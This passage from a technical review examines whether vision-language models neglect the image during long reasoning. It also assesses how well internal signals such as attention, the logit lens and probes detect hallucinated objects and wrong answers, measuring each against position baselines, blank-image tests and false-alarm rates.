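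A cleaner measure would compare attention to the image with attention to the original question. Both are fixed sets of tokens, so a longer answer dilutes attention to them equally. If the ratio of image attention to question attention fell, the model would be shifting attention away from the image specifically.

### Taking the image away halfway

Models seem to forget the image most during long chains of reasoning. In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested QVQ-72B-Preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, on the MathVista mathematics benchmark. They excluded the 30.9% of questions that the model could answer from the text alone. They then cut each solution off at one of eight points, removed the image, and had the model continue from what it had written.

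The model answered 43.1% of questions correctly when the image was present throughout, and 40.9% when Sun and colleagues removed it halfway through the answer. Accuracy fell by about 20 points when they removed it early. They conclude that the model relies too heavily on its own text in the second half, which limits its reasoning.

The accuracy figures don't support the "too heavily" part. A model would lose almost no accuracy if it had already written down every length and angle it needed, or if it was already ignoring the image in the second half and making mistakes as a result, since removing the image would then change nothing. Any harm from neglect would be among the 56.9% of questions that QVQ got wrong with the image in place, and the experiment can't show which of those errors, if any, neglect caused.

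Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026), in *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, ran a similar test on newer models prompted to reason step by step. They deleted the stored vectors of the image tokens after 20, 50, 100, 200 or 300 generated tokens. Early deletion clearly reduced accuracy, but deletion after about 200 tokens had almost no effect. Some of this decline in effect is automatic, because deletion can't affect a response that has already ended.

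Sun and colleagues made the model reprocess its earlier words without the image, so only the words themselves could carry visual information. Sammani and colleagues kept the vectors that the model had computed for its earlier words while it had the image, and these vectors may contain details that the words don't express. The small loss in QVQ is therefore the better evidence that written text can replace the image.

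Two other results fit that interpretation. When Sammani and colleagues gave another language model only the question and the written reasoning, its accuracy was close to the original model's on most benchmarks. But the reasoning may have included the answer, which the second model could have copied. Chen, Xu and colleagues found that correct responses contained an average of 20.76 of the annotated words for things in the picture, compared with 12.50 for incorrect ones. Models that describe more of what is visible seem to do better, although easier pictures might lead to both more description and more correct answers.

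### Seen but never said

Written text can replace the picture only for details it contains. *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a picture shows a red mug and a clock. A user first asks what is on the table and later asks for the time. If the first answer mentions only the mug, the model needs the image again to answer the second question.

The test used 80 images, each containing two suitable facts. For each image, the model received conversation histories of equal length that stated one fact and left out the other, then answered questions about both with and without access to the image. Stating a fact raised the correct answer's lead over a wrong alternative by 3.87 on the paper's scale when the image was unavailable, while access to the image raised it by 1.78. Stating the fact also reduced the image's benefit for answering the later question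 by 2.22, and the benefit fell in 79 of the 80 images. A fact that was visible in the image but unstated left no reliable trace in the text's vectors. The same pattern held in two unrelated models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Idefics3-8B.

A region that receives little attention early in a conversation may still be useful later. In 200 conversations with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the regions that received the most attention during the first question were slightly less useful for later questions (a correlation of −0.10 on a 4 × 4 grid). Keeping only the most attended regions did more damage than keeping only random ones. But in a quarter of a larger set of 2,064 conversations, removing the whole image after the first turn improved the model's predictions of the reference answers. Many later turns evidently don't require the image, and averaging over all turns hides the ones that do.

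### Counting colours with and without the words

Osaka and colleagues directly controlled what the text already supplies and when the model can access the image. They found that reasoned answers, unlike short ones, lose accuracy when the answer tokens can't attend to the image. The instruction to reason doesn't explain this loss, because the loss disappeared when they kept the instruction but forced Qwen2.5-VL-32B to answer immediately.

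Their simplest task asks how many objects of one colour appear among six or seven drawn shapes. When they blocked attention to the image from the start of a reasoned answer, accuracy fell by 24 to 28 points on 50 images. When they blocked it only after the model had written 32 tokens, the loss was about two thirds as large, and after 64 tokens it was small. On TallyQA, which asks for counts in real photographs, blocking after 32 tokens caused no loss.

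Although the model appears to need the image only at the beginning, the loss also depends on what the text contains. When the prompt listed the colour, shape and location of every object, blocking the image made no difference to accuracy at any point. Blocking it still reduced accuracy when the list left out the colours, which the answer depends on, or when the list was replaced with unrelated text of the same length.

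A second task resembles the one with the mug and the clock. The model first says which quarter of a picture contains a particular object, such as the only red triangle, and then counts the blue objects in that quarter. The first answer, "lower right", is correct but contains nothing about blue objects. The researchers replaced it with one of two 95-token answers, one naming the colours and shapes of the objects in the quarter and the other naming only their shapes. Blocking the image barely reduced accuracy when the text included the colours, but it still reduced accuracy when the text gave only the shapes.

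Words are not the only thing that can carry the information forward. The researchers took the first 64 tokens of an answer and replayed the identical words under two conditions. In one, the question tokens could attend to the image while the model processed them. In the other, they could not. The answer tokens then lost access to the image from the 65th token on:

| Where the first 64 tokens came from | Can the question attend to the image in the replay? | Accuracy without the cut | Accuracy with the cut | Loss in points |
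|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run with image access for the question | Yes | 87% | 81% | 6 |
| Run with image access for the question | No | 80% | 66% | 14 |
| Run without it | Yes | 83% | 67% | 16 |
| Run without it | No | 69% | 33% | 36 |

For the same words, the loss was 8 or 20 points larger when the question had no access to the image, so some visual information must have reached the text's vectors without appearing in its words. The question had already specified which detail the model needed, so its tokens could collect that detail from the image. In the experiment where unstated facts left no reliable trace, nothing in the earlier text had asked for them. The score in the last row of the table is at the level of guessing, since a constant answer would score about 33%, so the full loss might have been larger.

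In the most informative comparison, Osaka and colleagues timed the cut by what the model had written. They cut off access to the image either just before the model named the first relevant colour or once its text contained enough to determine the count. The early cut reduced accuracy by 16.7 points, and the late cut did not reduce it. When the question was also cut off from the image, accuracy fell by 29.0 points with the early cut and 1.4 with the late one.

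Position in the text does not produce this difference. At the 64th token, some answers already contained the colours they needed and others contained nothing useful. When the question could attend to the image, 42 answers of the first kind were correct both with and without the cut, while the cut reduced the number of correct answers of the second kind from 27 to 23. When the question could not attend to the image, the cut reduced the number of correct answers of the second kind from 62 to 29.

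After the model had written the colours, replacing its image vectors with those of a recoloured scene no longer shifted its answers towards that scene's count. Recolouring an object in a different quarter changed accuracy by only about one point, so the shift seen before the colours were written came from changing the relevant objects rather than from changing the vectors in just any way.

These results are good evidence that much of the apparent forgetting is harmless, at least in short counting problems. They don't prove that writing the colours down lets the model do without the image, because by the later point it has also processed more text and may have settled on an answer internally. The researchers used the true colours to decide where to cut, and they ran the stage and swap tests on only one model. Text that states the colours gave InternVL3-14B the same protection, both in the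 simple task and in the two-part conversations. In that model, though, access to the image during the question made a difference only at the start of the answer.

### Errors after a comma

Captions differ from counting problems because each new object may require a detail that the text doesn't contain. This may be why *SAGE* found that errors clustered at transitions. In descriptions of photographs, 88.4% of hallucination errors came within five tokens of a "sink token", which the paper defines using a list of punctuation marks and conjunctions such as "and" and "but". These are different from the background image patches that act as sinks.

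The figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If one of these tokens came every eight tokens, five eighths of all words would fall within the window. Object names probably fall there more often, because a caption that lists "a bowl, a cup and two forks" puts most of its objects right after a comma or a conjunction. Comparing the figure with the percentage for correctly named objects would show whether errors cluster there.

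*SAGE* provides some indirect evidence that these points matter. When it adjusted attention to the image at each one, 21.3% of LLaVA-1.5's captions contained an invented object, compared with 39.4% when the adjustment came at every tenth token instead. This suggests that timing matters, but the two schedules may also differ in how often they intervene. A comma could also be a useful moment to intervene because a new object follows, whether or not the comma itself draws attention away from the image.

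### What harmful neglect would look like

Neglecting the image does harm if a later step needs a visual detail that the text so far doesn't supply, and the model fails to retrieve it from image tokens that contain it and remain available. The experiments that remove the image show what happens when the model can't retrieve the detail. Chen, Chen and colleagues examined 14 conversations that depended heavily on the image, and found that after part of it was deleted, the model's most common error was to deny that something was there. Similarly, in 43 of the 67 errors that Osaka and colleagues examined after a cut at the 64th token, the model stated that the object from the first question was the only one present. The researchers forced these failures, so the results don't show that a model with full access to the image makes the same mistake.

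The nearest evidence from models with full access is that long reasoning can lower accuracy on questions that mainly require looking at the image. Sammani and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-4B scored 71.8% on RealWorldQA, a test of spatial understanding in photographs, when it answered directly. A structured reasoning prompt lowered this to 64.2%, and stopping the reasoning at 300 tokens recovered 3.8 points. But a plain instruction to think step by step lowered the score by only 2 points, and the structured prompt raised the model's score on mathematics problems from 58.2% to 70.9%. The problem was less pronounced in GPT-5.2. Extra text might lower accuracy because the model stops using the image, but it might also introduce a wrong assumption that the model follows even while attending to the image.

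An experiment could separate these explanations by asking for the same unstated detail after different amounts of accurate but irrelevant text. If the strawberry were on a green plate, for example, the model could be asked to name the plate's colour after 50 tokens or after 1,000. If accuracy fell with length, replacing the image vectors with those from a picture of a white plate would test whether the model was still using the image. The swap should change the answer to "white" if it was, and otherwise have little effect. Raising the image tokens' match scores just enough to offset the added text would then show whether dilution caused the drop in accuracy.

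## Can internal signals detect invented objects in a description?

As a description gets longer, attention to the image falls and invented objects become more common. A detector that flags words with little attention on the image will therefore catch many invented objects just because it flags words near the end. An internal signal is worth using only if it detects invented objects better than a count of the tokens before each word.

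### Seven scores and a token count

Chen and colleagues ran this comparison on seven published detectors. Six open models described 5,000 photographs from MSCOCO in detail, and CHAIR labelled the objects in the captions as real or invented. Each detector then scored the first token of each object's first mention. All seven give higher scores to more suspicious words, unlike the consistency check of Wang, Yang and colleagues, which gives only a yes or no.

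| Detector | What makes a word suspicious | Average AUROC | Average AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | The model gave the word a low probability when writing it | 0.703 | 0.410 |
| Entropy | The next-token probabilities were spread over many words | 0.719 | 0.422 |
| Internal confidence | The logit lens gives the word a low probability at every image token in every layer | 0.762 | 0.481 |
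| Contextual Lens | The word's vector is unlike the vector of every image token | 0.732 | 0.434 |
| GLSim | The word's vector is unlike those of the last prompt token and of the image tokens that best match the word under the logit lens | 0.795 | 0.493 |
| SVAR | The word puts little attention on image tokens in a chosen range of layers | 0.813 | 0.504 |
| PAS | The word puts much attention on the caption so far | 0.812 | 0.487 |
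| Position | The word comes late in the caption | 0.797 | 0.455 |
| Position divided by caption length | The word comes late for a caption of that length | 0.805 | 0.490 |
| Random guessing | – | 0.500 | 0.214 |

Likelihood and entropy are black-box scores, while the next five require access to the model's internals. Contextual Lens and GLSim compare vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Jiang, Chen and colleagues introduced SVAR, the summed visual attention ratio. PAS stands for Prelim Attention Score.

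Scoring a word by its position in the caption doesn't use the image, the network, or the identity of the object the word names. It still came within 0.016 of the best detector's average AUROC. On both LLaVA-1.5 models, position divided by caption length beat all seven detectors, but this score can't be computed until the caption is finished.

Internal signals have a clearer advantage on the three newer models. The best detector beat both versions of position by at least 0.051 on Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.032 on InternVL2-8B and 0.075 on Gemma-4-E4B. But the best detector was SVAR on the first two and GLSim on Gemma, which someone choosing a detector in advance would not know. GLSim scored 0.802 on Gemma but only 0.647 on Qwen3-VL, below plain likelihood. Contextual Lens scored 0.867 on InstructBLIP but 0.539 on Gemma, close to chance.

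To test whether the captions or the models caused these failures, Chen and colleagues had one model write a caption and another compute the detector's score. GLSim did worst with Qwen3-VL's vectors and Contextual Lens did worst with Gemma's, whichever model wrote the caption. The failures therefore seem to come from how each model represents images and words, so a detector's good result on one model is weak evidence that it will work well on another.

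### Moving a word to an earlier position

In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the scores from Contextual Lens, GLSim, SVAR and PAS all rise with an object's position in the description (rank correlations of at least 0.70). This trend alone isn't a fault, since small, unclear objects tend to be mentioned late, and a detector could score them higher because the model has less evidence for them.

Chen and colleagues therefore changed the position of words directly. For objects mentioned in the fifth sentence of a caption or later, they deleted all the complete sentences before the object and recomputed the scores. Deletion moves the word forward but also removes what the earlier sentences said. As a control, they instead replaced those sentences with text of similar length that would suit any picture, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." This removes the content but leaves the word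 roughly where it was.

If deletion lowers a word's suspicion score by 1.00 and replacement lowers it by 0.07, position accounts for 93% of the drop. SVAR had this share in LLaVA-1.5-13B, and the shares for PAS, GLSim and Contextual Lens were about 98%, 67% and 20%. Internal confidence cannot change in this test because the image tokens come before the caption and never attend to it.

The high shares for SVAR and PAS make sense because both scores depend on how many caption tokens came before. PAS adds up attention over those tokens, so it is zero for the first word and tends to grow as the caption gets longer. SVAR measures the image's share of attention, which the same tokens reduce.

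These percentages show how a score changes when a word moves, not how much of a detector's accuracy comes from position. A score can rise gradually through a caption and still separate real objects from invented ones at any given point. On the three newer models, moving a word changed the white-box scores less.

Likelihood shifted the other way. Object words are harder to predict with less preceding text, so the model gave them lower probabilities without the earlier sentences, and the detector scored them as more suspicious.

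### Grey pictures and small objects first

When Chen and colleagues replaced the photographs with a grey picture, only two detectors, SVAR and PAS, kept working on three older models. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, one of those models, likelihood, entropy and internal confidence fell to chance or below, and Contextual Lens and GLSim were just above it. SVAR and PAS were more sensitive to the image on newer models, where SVAR got worse on Qwen3-VL and Gemma, and PAS got worse on InternVL2.

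An object's position in a caption predicts errors only when models describe the obvious things first. Chen and colleagues changed the order by asking for the smallest and least noticeable objects first, as a blind user of a description app might. LLaVA-1.5-13B then invented objects much earlier in its captions. For objects that appeared in both versions of a caption, SVAR and PAS fell almost to chance and did worse than internal confidence, Contextual Lens and GLSim. The drop was smaller on the three newer models.

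The grey picture also helps separate two kinds of error. If the model's most likely next word is still the invented object when the grey picture replaces the image, the text so far is enough to produce the error. On these errors, every white-box detector beat both black-box detectors on LLaVA-1.5-13B, by 0.12 to 0.24 in AUPRC. On the remaining errors, which depend on the image, the white-box detectors had no consistent advantage, and on Qwen3-VL and InternVL2 they all did worse than the black-box detectors.

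Part of this contrast follows from how the test is designed. A word that the model would choose without the picture will usually have a high probability with it too, so a detector that looks for improbable words will miss it. The result still suggests that the detectors catch different errors and that combining them should help.

Chen and colleagues confirmed this by training a logistic regression on 5,000 other images and adding the scores in groups. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, where 22.8% of objects were invented, AUPRC rose as follows:

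| Scores in the combination | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Position | 0.51 |
| + SVAR and PAS | 0.53 |
| + Contextual Lens and GLSim | 0.61 |
| + Internal confidence | 0.66 |
| + Likelihood and entropy | 0.71 |

Adding SVAR and PAS to position barely improved detection, even though they were added before the other scores. Likelihood and entropy were the weakest detectors on average, but adding them to all the other scores still improved detection. The full combination reached an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for position alone, and was the best version on all six models. Unlike the separate scores, it needs thousands of labelled captions for training. On Qwen3-VL and Gemma, SVAR and PAS added more and the black-box scores added less.

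### More attention at each position, less on average

Position can also distort the basic finding behind SVAR, that models attend less to the image when they invent an object. Suppose the attention on the image were as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Objects | Attention early in the caption | Attention late in the caption | Share of mentions that come early | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
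| Real | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Invented | 0.32 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.16 |

The average for real objects is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26, and for invented ones it is 0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.16. Invented objects receive more attention both early and late, but their average is lower because most of them come late, when attention is lower. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the pooled data.

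Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, found this reversal in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of 5,000 photographs. In layers 5 to 18, where Jiang, Chen and colleagues had reported less attention for invented objects, the pooled averages showed the same pattern. At most individual positions, however, invented objects received at least as much attention as real ones. The *HaloProbe* measure differs slightly from SVAR because it averages attention over the 20 most attended patches instead of summing it over the whole image.

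Repetition has a similar effect. Models attend more to the image when they first mention an object than when they repeat it, and they repeat real objects more often than invented ones. An average over all mentions therefore understates the attention that real objects receive. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention between real and invented objects largely disappeared.

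When position and repetition are the same, the total attention on the image is a weak indicator of whether an object is real. This probably resolves much of the earlier conflict between Jiang, Chen and colleagues, who found a gap in attention, and Wang, Yang and colleagues, who found none.

### Combining position with internal evidence

In ordinary captions, objects mentioned late are more likely to be invented, so a detector should take position into account. But a classifier that receives position along with thousands of internal measurements may rely on position, the easier clue, and learn little from the rest. Zohrabi and colleagues designed HaloProbe to avoid this by training two networks and combining their outputs.

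Let $R$ mean that an object is real and $\bar{R}$ that it is invented. Let $E$ stand for the external features (position and repetition) and $D$ for the internal ones. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the object is real:

$$\frac{P(R \mid D, E)}{P(\bar{R} \mid D, E)} = \frac{P(D \mid R, E)}{P(D \mid \bar{R}, E)} \times \frac{P(R \mid E)}{P(\bar{R} \mid E)}$$

The last factor is the odds that an object is real, given only its position and repetition. A small network estimates these odds from ordinary captions, and its output $g$ is the probability that an object with those external features is real.

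The main network trains on resampled data in which real and invented objects are equally common for every combination of external features. Position then predicts nothing by itself, and the last factor equals 1. If the network's output is $f$, its odds $f/(1-f)$ therefore estimate the middle factor, which is the strength of the internal evidence. Multiplying the two odds and converting back to a probability gives

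$$P(R \mid D, E) = \frac{fg}{fg + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

Suppose the internal evidence counts against an object, with $f = 0.3$, but the object appears early in the description, where 90% of objects are real. The probability that it is real is then 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. If the object appeared where only half of the objects are real, the same evidence would give a probability of 0.3.

The internal features include the mean and the entropy of the 20 largest image attention weights in each of LLaVA's 1,024 heads, at the object word and at the next token. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, HaloProbe reached an AUROC of 0.935 and an accuracy of 90.0%, compared with 84.6% accuracy for calling every object real. The AUROC was 0.918 on Shikra and 0.936 on MiniGPT-4.

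The paper reports a recall of 95.8% and a precision of 92.5%, but these figures measure how well HaloProbe identifies real objects. With about 15% of objects invented, they imply that it flags about 57% of the invented objects and wrongly flags about 4% of the real ones. The comparison with other detectors is also rough, because Zohrabi and colleagues copied those detectors' scores from other papers. Some of the scores came from 200 images that researchers had picked because they provoke hallucination.

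In their tests of separate features, position and repetition alone gave an AUROC of 0.817, and internal features alone gave 0.921. Replacing the attention weights with noise lowered the full detector's AUROC to 0.828, so most of the internal information was in those weights. Individual attention heads can therefore provide a strong signal even though average attention is misleading.

Those attention weights could reveal the word's position, as SVAR does, so Zohrabi and colleagues also tested the main network on data where real and invented objects were equally common at each position. Its AUROC fell only from 0.923 to 0.877. This is good evidence that attention in separate heads contains a lot of information about errors beyond the word's position, at least in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

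The balanced training itself mattered less. A network trained on ordinary data ranked objects just as well, scoring 0.876 on the same balanced test. Balanced training did help with objects at unusual positions in the description. For invented objects at tokens 10 to 30 and real ones at tokens 110 to 130, HaloProbe's average accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 52.7% for an ordinary classifier. Guessing would give 50%, so even HaloProbe is unreliable when an object's position is misleading. Zohrabi and colleagues also use its scores to choose among candidate captions, but they do not test HaloProbe with a blank image.

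### Newer detectors and the two checks

Other detectors from 2026 also reportedly improve on the older scores. The important checks are whether each one outperforms position on the same captions and whether it stops working when the image is blank.

Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisER*, start from the problem that an invented microwave can suit a kitchen as well as a real refrigerator does. Their detector needs no training on labelled captions. It combines two scores, Visual Evidence and Visual Reliance:

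$$\text{VE} = \cos(h_{\text{prompt}}, h_o) \; \sigma\!\left(\frac{M}{\tau}\right) \qquad \text{VR} = \frac{S_{\text{image}}}{S_{\text{image}} + S_{\text{text}}}$$

The cosine measures how similar the object word's vector, $h_o$, is to the last prompt token's vector. $M$ is the probability that the logit lens gives the word, summed over all image tokens, and $\tau$ is the average of $M$ on a separate set of images. The function $\sigma$ turns the ratio $M/\tau$ into a factor between 0.5 and 1. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this factor averaged 0.69 for real objects and 0.56 for invented ones. If the refrigerator and the microwave both had a cosine of 0.8, multiplying it by these averages would give VE scores of 0.55 and 0.45, respectively.

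In Visual Reliance, $S_{\text{image}}$ is the word's similarity to the image tokens that best match it, and $S_{\text{text}}$ is its average similarity to the ten closest words in the caption so far. A low ratio suggests the word came from the text. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the final score weights VE at 0.4 and VR at 0.6.

On 500 MSCOCO photographs, VisER's AUROC averaged 0.849 over four models, compared with 0.813 for GLSim, the best of seven older detectors. VisER also did better than asking the model about each object it had named, with questions such as "Is there a microwave in the image?" On equal numbers of real and invented objects from LLaVA-1.5-7B, VisER classified 78.7% correctly. The model's own answers were correct for 67.8%, because it answered "yes" too often.

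When Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested VisER with blank images, its AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.714 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 0.838 to 0.619 on LLaVA-1.5-13B. These drops show that the detector uses the image, but a good part of its performance on the smaller model doesn't depend on one. Position in the caption may explain some of the performance that remains. $S_{\text{text}}$ tends to rise as a caption grows, because the ten closest words are usually closer when there are more words. The paper does not compare VisER with position.

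The Instruction Lens Score instead looks for visual evidence in the instruction tokens, which are the tokens of a prompt such as "Please describe the image in detail". Lai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Lens Score*, applied the logit lens to these tokens and found that they gave real objects high probabilities and invented ones low probabilities more consistently than the image tokens did. They argue that the instruction tokens filter out misleading visual information. Their detector also needs no training:

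$$S = 0.4\, c\, L + 0.6\, \bar{c}\, C$$

Here $c$ is the highest probability of the object word at any instruction token, and $\bar{c}$ is the word's average probability over the four instruction tokens where it is most probable. $L$ is the similarity between the word's vector and the best-matching image tokens, and $C$ measures how close the word's vector is to the average vector of those four instruction tokens. A high $S$ means the object is probably real.

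The AUROC on MSCOCO was 0.869 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.810 for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.832 and 0.754 for the best older detector on each model. On Objects365, a dataset with 365 kinds of object, the AUROC was 0.763 for LLaVA and 0.774 for Qwen. Computing the detection score for LLaVA took about 0.1 seconds, compared with 1.9 seconds to write the caption.

Lai and colleagues' main experiments include neither a position baseline nor a blank-image test. However, $c$ cannot change with the word's position, because the instruction comes before the caption. Alone, $c$ reached 0.804 on LLaVA and 0.771 on Qwen3-VL, compared with 0.735 and 0.677 for internal confidence. Much of the detector's success is therefore not a direct effect of position, but it could still be an effect of expectation. Instruction tokens might favour "person" because photographs usually contain people, and a blank-image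 test would show how much of the score comes from that.

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, look at where in the image the evidence lies. For each layer, they take the 10% of patches with the most attention, group neighbouring ones into blobs and discard small blobs, which are often attention sinks. They then compute

$$\text{dispersion} = (1 - m) \, H$$

where $m$ is the attention inside the remaining blobs, and $H$ is the entropy of the attention outside the top patches, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 0.4 of the attention in blobs and an entropy of 0.9, dispersion is 0.54. A second measure is the average cosine similarity between the word's vector and the patches most similar to it. A classifier trained on both measures from every layer reached an AUROC of 0.88 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.94 on both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B. The best rival scored 0.85, 0.89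 and 0.89.

Nguyen and colleagues report neither check, though position could affect their results in two ways. First, if $m$ is a share of all attention, it will shrink as the text grows, so dispersion would rise with position much as PAS does. Second, later objects could be more likely to be wrongly labelled as invented. GPT-4o marked an object as invented if it appeared in neither the human captions nor the dataset's object list. A real object that the annotators left out would therefore count as invented, and these omissions are often the small details that models mention last.

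| Study | Needs labelled captions? | AUROC on LLaVA-1.5-7B | Compared with position? | AUROC with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zohrabi and colleagues | Yes | 0.935 | Yes (0.817, with repetition) | Not tested |
| Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | No | 0.862 | No | 0.714 |
| Lai and colleagues | No | 0.869 | Not in the main experiments | Not in the main experiments |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Yes | 0.88 | No | Not tested |

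The position baseline from Chen and colleagues, which scored 0.834 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, can't fill the gaps because scores vary too much between studies. With the same model and layers, SVAR scored 0.811 in their study and 0.744 in the study by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues. This difference is larger than the margin by which VisER or the Instruction Lens Score beats GLSim on that model. A fair comparison needs the position of each word in the same captions, which takes almost no computation.

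The AUROC figures in the table can't be used to rank the methods either, because the studies use different images and labels. HaloProbe's figure also includes repeated mentions of an object, which are easier to classify because they are usually real.

### How many alarms would be false?

AUROC does not depend on how common invented objects are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose a detector flags 80% of invented objects and 20% of real ones. That is roughly what an AUROC of 0.88 allows if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Lai and colleagues measured three hallucination rates that show what would happen per 1,000 objects:

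| Model | Share of objects invented | Invented objects flagged | Real objects flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 22.3% | 179 | 155 | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10.7% | 85 | 179 | 32% |
| LLaVA-RLAIF-V-7B, a version with further training | 6.7% | 54 | 187 | 22% |

About two in three alarms would be false with the better model, and nearly four in five with the further-trained LLaVA. These figures are optimistic, because the Instruction Lens Score reached an AUROC of only about 0.81 on Qwen3-VL and 0.80 on the further-trained LLaVA. The training had presumably removed the errors that were easiest to detect, so the remaining errors were rarer and harder to detect.

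In the captions that Hasanebrahimi and colleagues collected from LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model named about three real objects per picture. Flagging 20% of them would produce about six false alarms in every ten captions, which would interrupt users frequently.

With a stricter threshold, a detector's alarms are more often correct, but it misses more invented objects. At the threshold used for HaloProbe's published figures, about 71% of its alarms would be correct when 15% of the objects mentioned are invented. If it flagged the same shares of real and invented objects for a model that invents 6.7% of the objects it mentions, only half of its alarms would be correct, and it would still miss more than 40% of the invented objects.

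Some of these errors come from the labels. As Chen and colleagues point out, CHAIR counts "people" as invented when a caption calls an empty park a great place for people to enjoy. But rare errors cause the same difficulty in a simpler setting. Nguyen and colleagues tested their detector on a sample of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers to POPE questions, and 6.1% of those answers were wrong. Their detector had the best F1 of the six they compared, but it was only 0.41. A detector would get that score if, for example, it caught 41% of the errors and 59% of its alarms were false.

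## Can a monitor judge short answers and written reasoning?

Many questions about images have answers of only a word or two. The position shortcut that helps caption detectors doesn't work for these answers, because they all come at the same place. A monitor might try to judge whether the answer is correct or whether it came from the image. These are different tasks, because a model can answer correctly without using the image, and can misread an image that it relies on completely.

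### Sharp attention does not mean a correct answer

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested the intuition that an answer is more trustworthy when the model's attention is concentrated. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, they averaged each layer's attention over its heads and measured the shape of the resulting map in two ways. The first was entropy, which is low when a few patches hold most of the attention. The second was the number of separate regions, beyond the first, formed by the strongest attention.

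Neither the number of extra attention regions nor entropy predicted whether an answer was correct. Over 3,090 questions, their correlations with correctness were 0.001 and −0.012, respectively, and both 95% confidence intervals were within 0.05 of zero. Individual cases suggest why. In about 15% of LLaVA's errors, attention formed a single tight region on the right object. In about 22% of its correct answers, attention was scattered, mostly because the question was about the whole scene, such as whether it was raining.

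Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention still lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma, though only a comparison with masking random patches would show whether these patches mattered more than others. Attention also contains some information about errors that the two measures miss. A classifier trained on the full attention maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA reached an AUROC of 0.725. The maps were averaged over heads, and HaloProbe's results on captions suggest that separate heads would have been more informative.

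### A probe for wrong answers

Mann and colleagues also trained a probe to predict from the residual stream whether an answer was correct. They compared it with simpler signals on the adversarial version of POPE, with these AUROCs:

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Probe on the best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |
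| Agreement among ten samples | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |

The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and measured agreement as the share that matched the most common answer. This takes ten times as much compute as a single answer, but it needs no labelled examples or access to the network's internals, and it beat the probe on PaliGemma.

The two scores above 0.95 rest on little data. The test used 200 of the 1,000 questions, and Qwen2-VL answers 87.4% of POPE correctly, so its score depends on about 25 wrong answers. A monitor could also exploit the yes/no format by treating every "yes" as more suspicious than every "no". Half of the objects in POPE are absent, so if all of Qwen2-VL's errors were false "yes" answers, this shortcut would give an AUROC of 0.71. That can't explain the score of 0.971, but a similar shortcut could explain much of PaliGemma's 0.738.

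The choice of layer also matters a great deal. A linear probe on LLaVA's final layer scored only 0.620, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's recommendation to start at layer 31 of a 32-layer model.

Mann and colleagues argue that LLaVA's reliability depends on a handful of neurons. Their evidence is that removing the five neurons the probe weighted most lowered accuracy on 200 questions from 54.5% to 52.5%, a difference of four answers, while removing five random neurons did not lower it. In PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, removing about half of the entries in a layer's vector lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point.

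### Do such probes transfer?

POPE asks only whether an object is present. The probe has a much weaker advantage on the other three benchmarks, which cover open-ended reasoning, general questions and text in photographs. Across all four benchmarks, it beat the answer's probability in 7 of 12 comparisons. It won all four with LLaVA, two with PaliGemma and only POPE with Qwen2-VL. For PaliGemma, the answer's probability had an AUROC of 0.892 on general questions and 0.859 on text in photographs, compared with 0.795 and 0.806 for the probe. The model's own confidence therefore seems to be unusually uninformative on POPE.

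Even these comparisons aren't a clean test of transfer, because the paper does not specify whether the researchers retrained the probe for each benchmark. A clean test would be to train the probe on POPE and apply it unchanged to questions about text. Until a probe passes such a test, anyone using one needs labelled errors from their own task.

Zollicoffer, Vu and Bhattarai (2025), in *Diverging Towards Hallucination*, read the scores that the model assigns to the whole vocabulary at each of the first ten tokens. Their method, Multi-Token Reliability Estimation (MTRE), trains a small network to turn each token's scores into a probability $p_t$ that the answer is reliable, then adds up the evidence:

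$$\Lambda = \sum_{t=1}^{10} \ln \frac{p_t}{1 - p_t}$$

The answer passes if $\Lambda$ is at least zero. If the first three tokens gave 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the sum would be 0.41 − 0.41 − 1.39 = −1.39, and the method would flag an answer that would have passed on its first token alone. The sum will tend to be overconfident because it treats the tokens as independent evidence, which they are not.

The extra tokens help on some tasks. Averaged over four models, the AUROC for catching wrong counts of overlapping circles was 0.924, compared with 0.871 for a linear probe on the first token alone. For overlapping triangles it was 0.913 against 0.845. The extra tokens did not help on MathVista's mathematics problems (0.713 against 0.714). Zollicoffer and colleagues also tested the methods on recognising deceptive questions and unsafe requests, and on these tasks the first token did as well as ten. They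 trained the method separately for each dataset, so these results provide little evidence about transfer either.

### Describing pictures that nobody supplied

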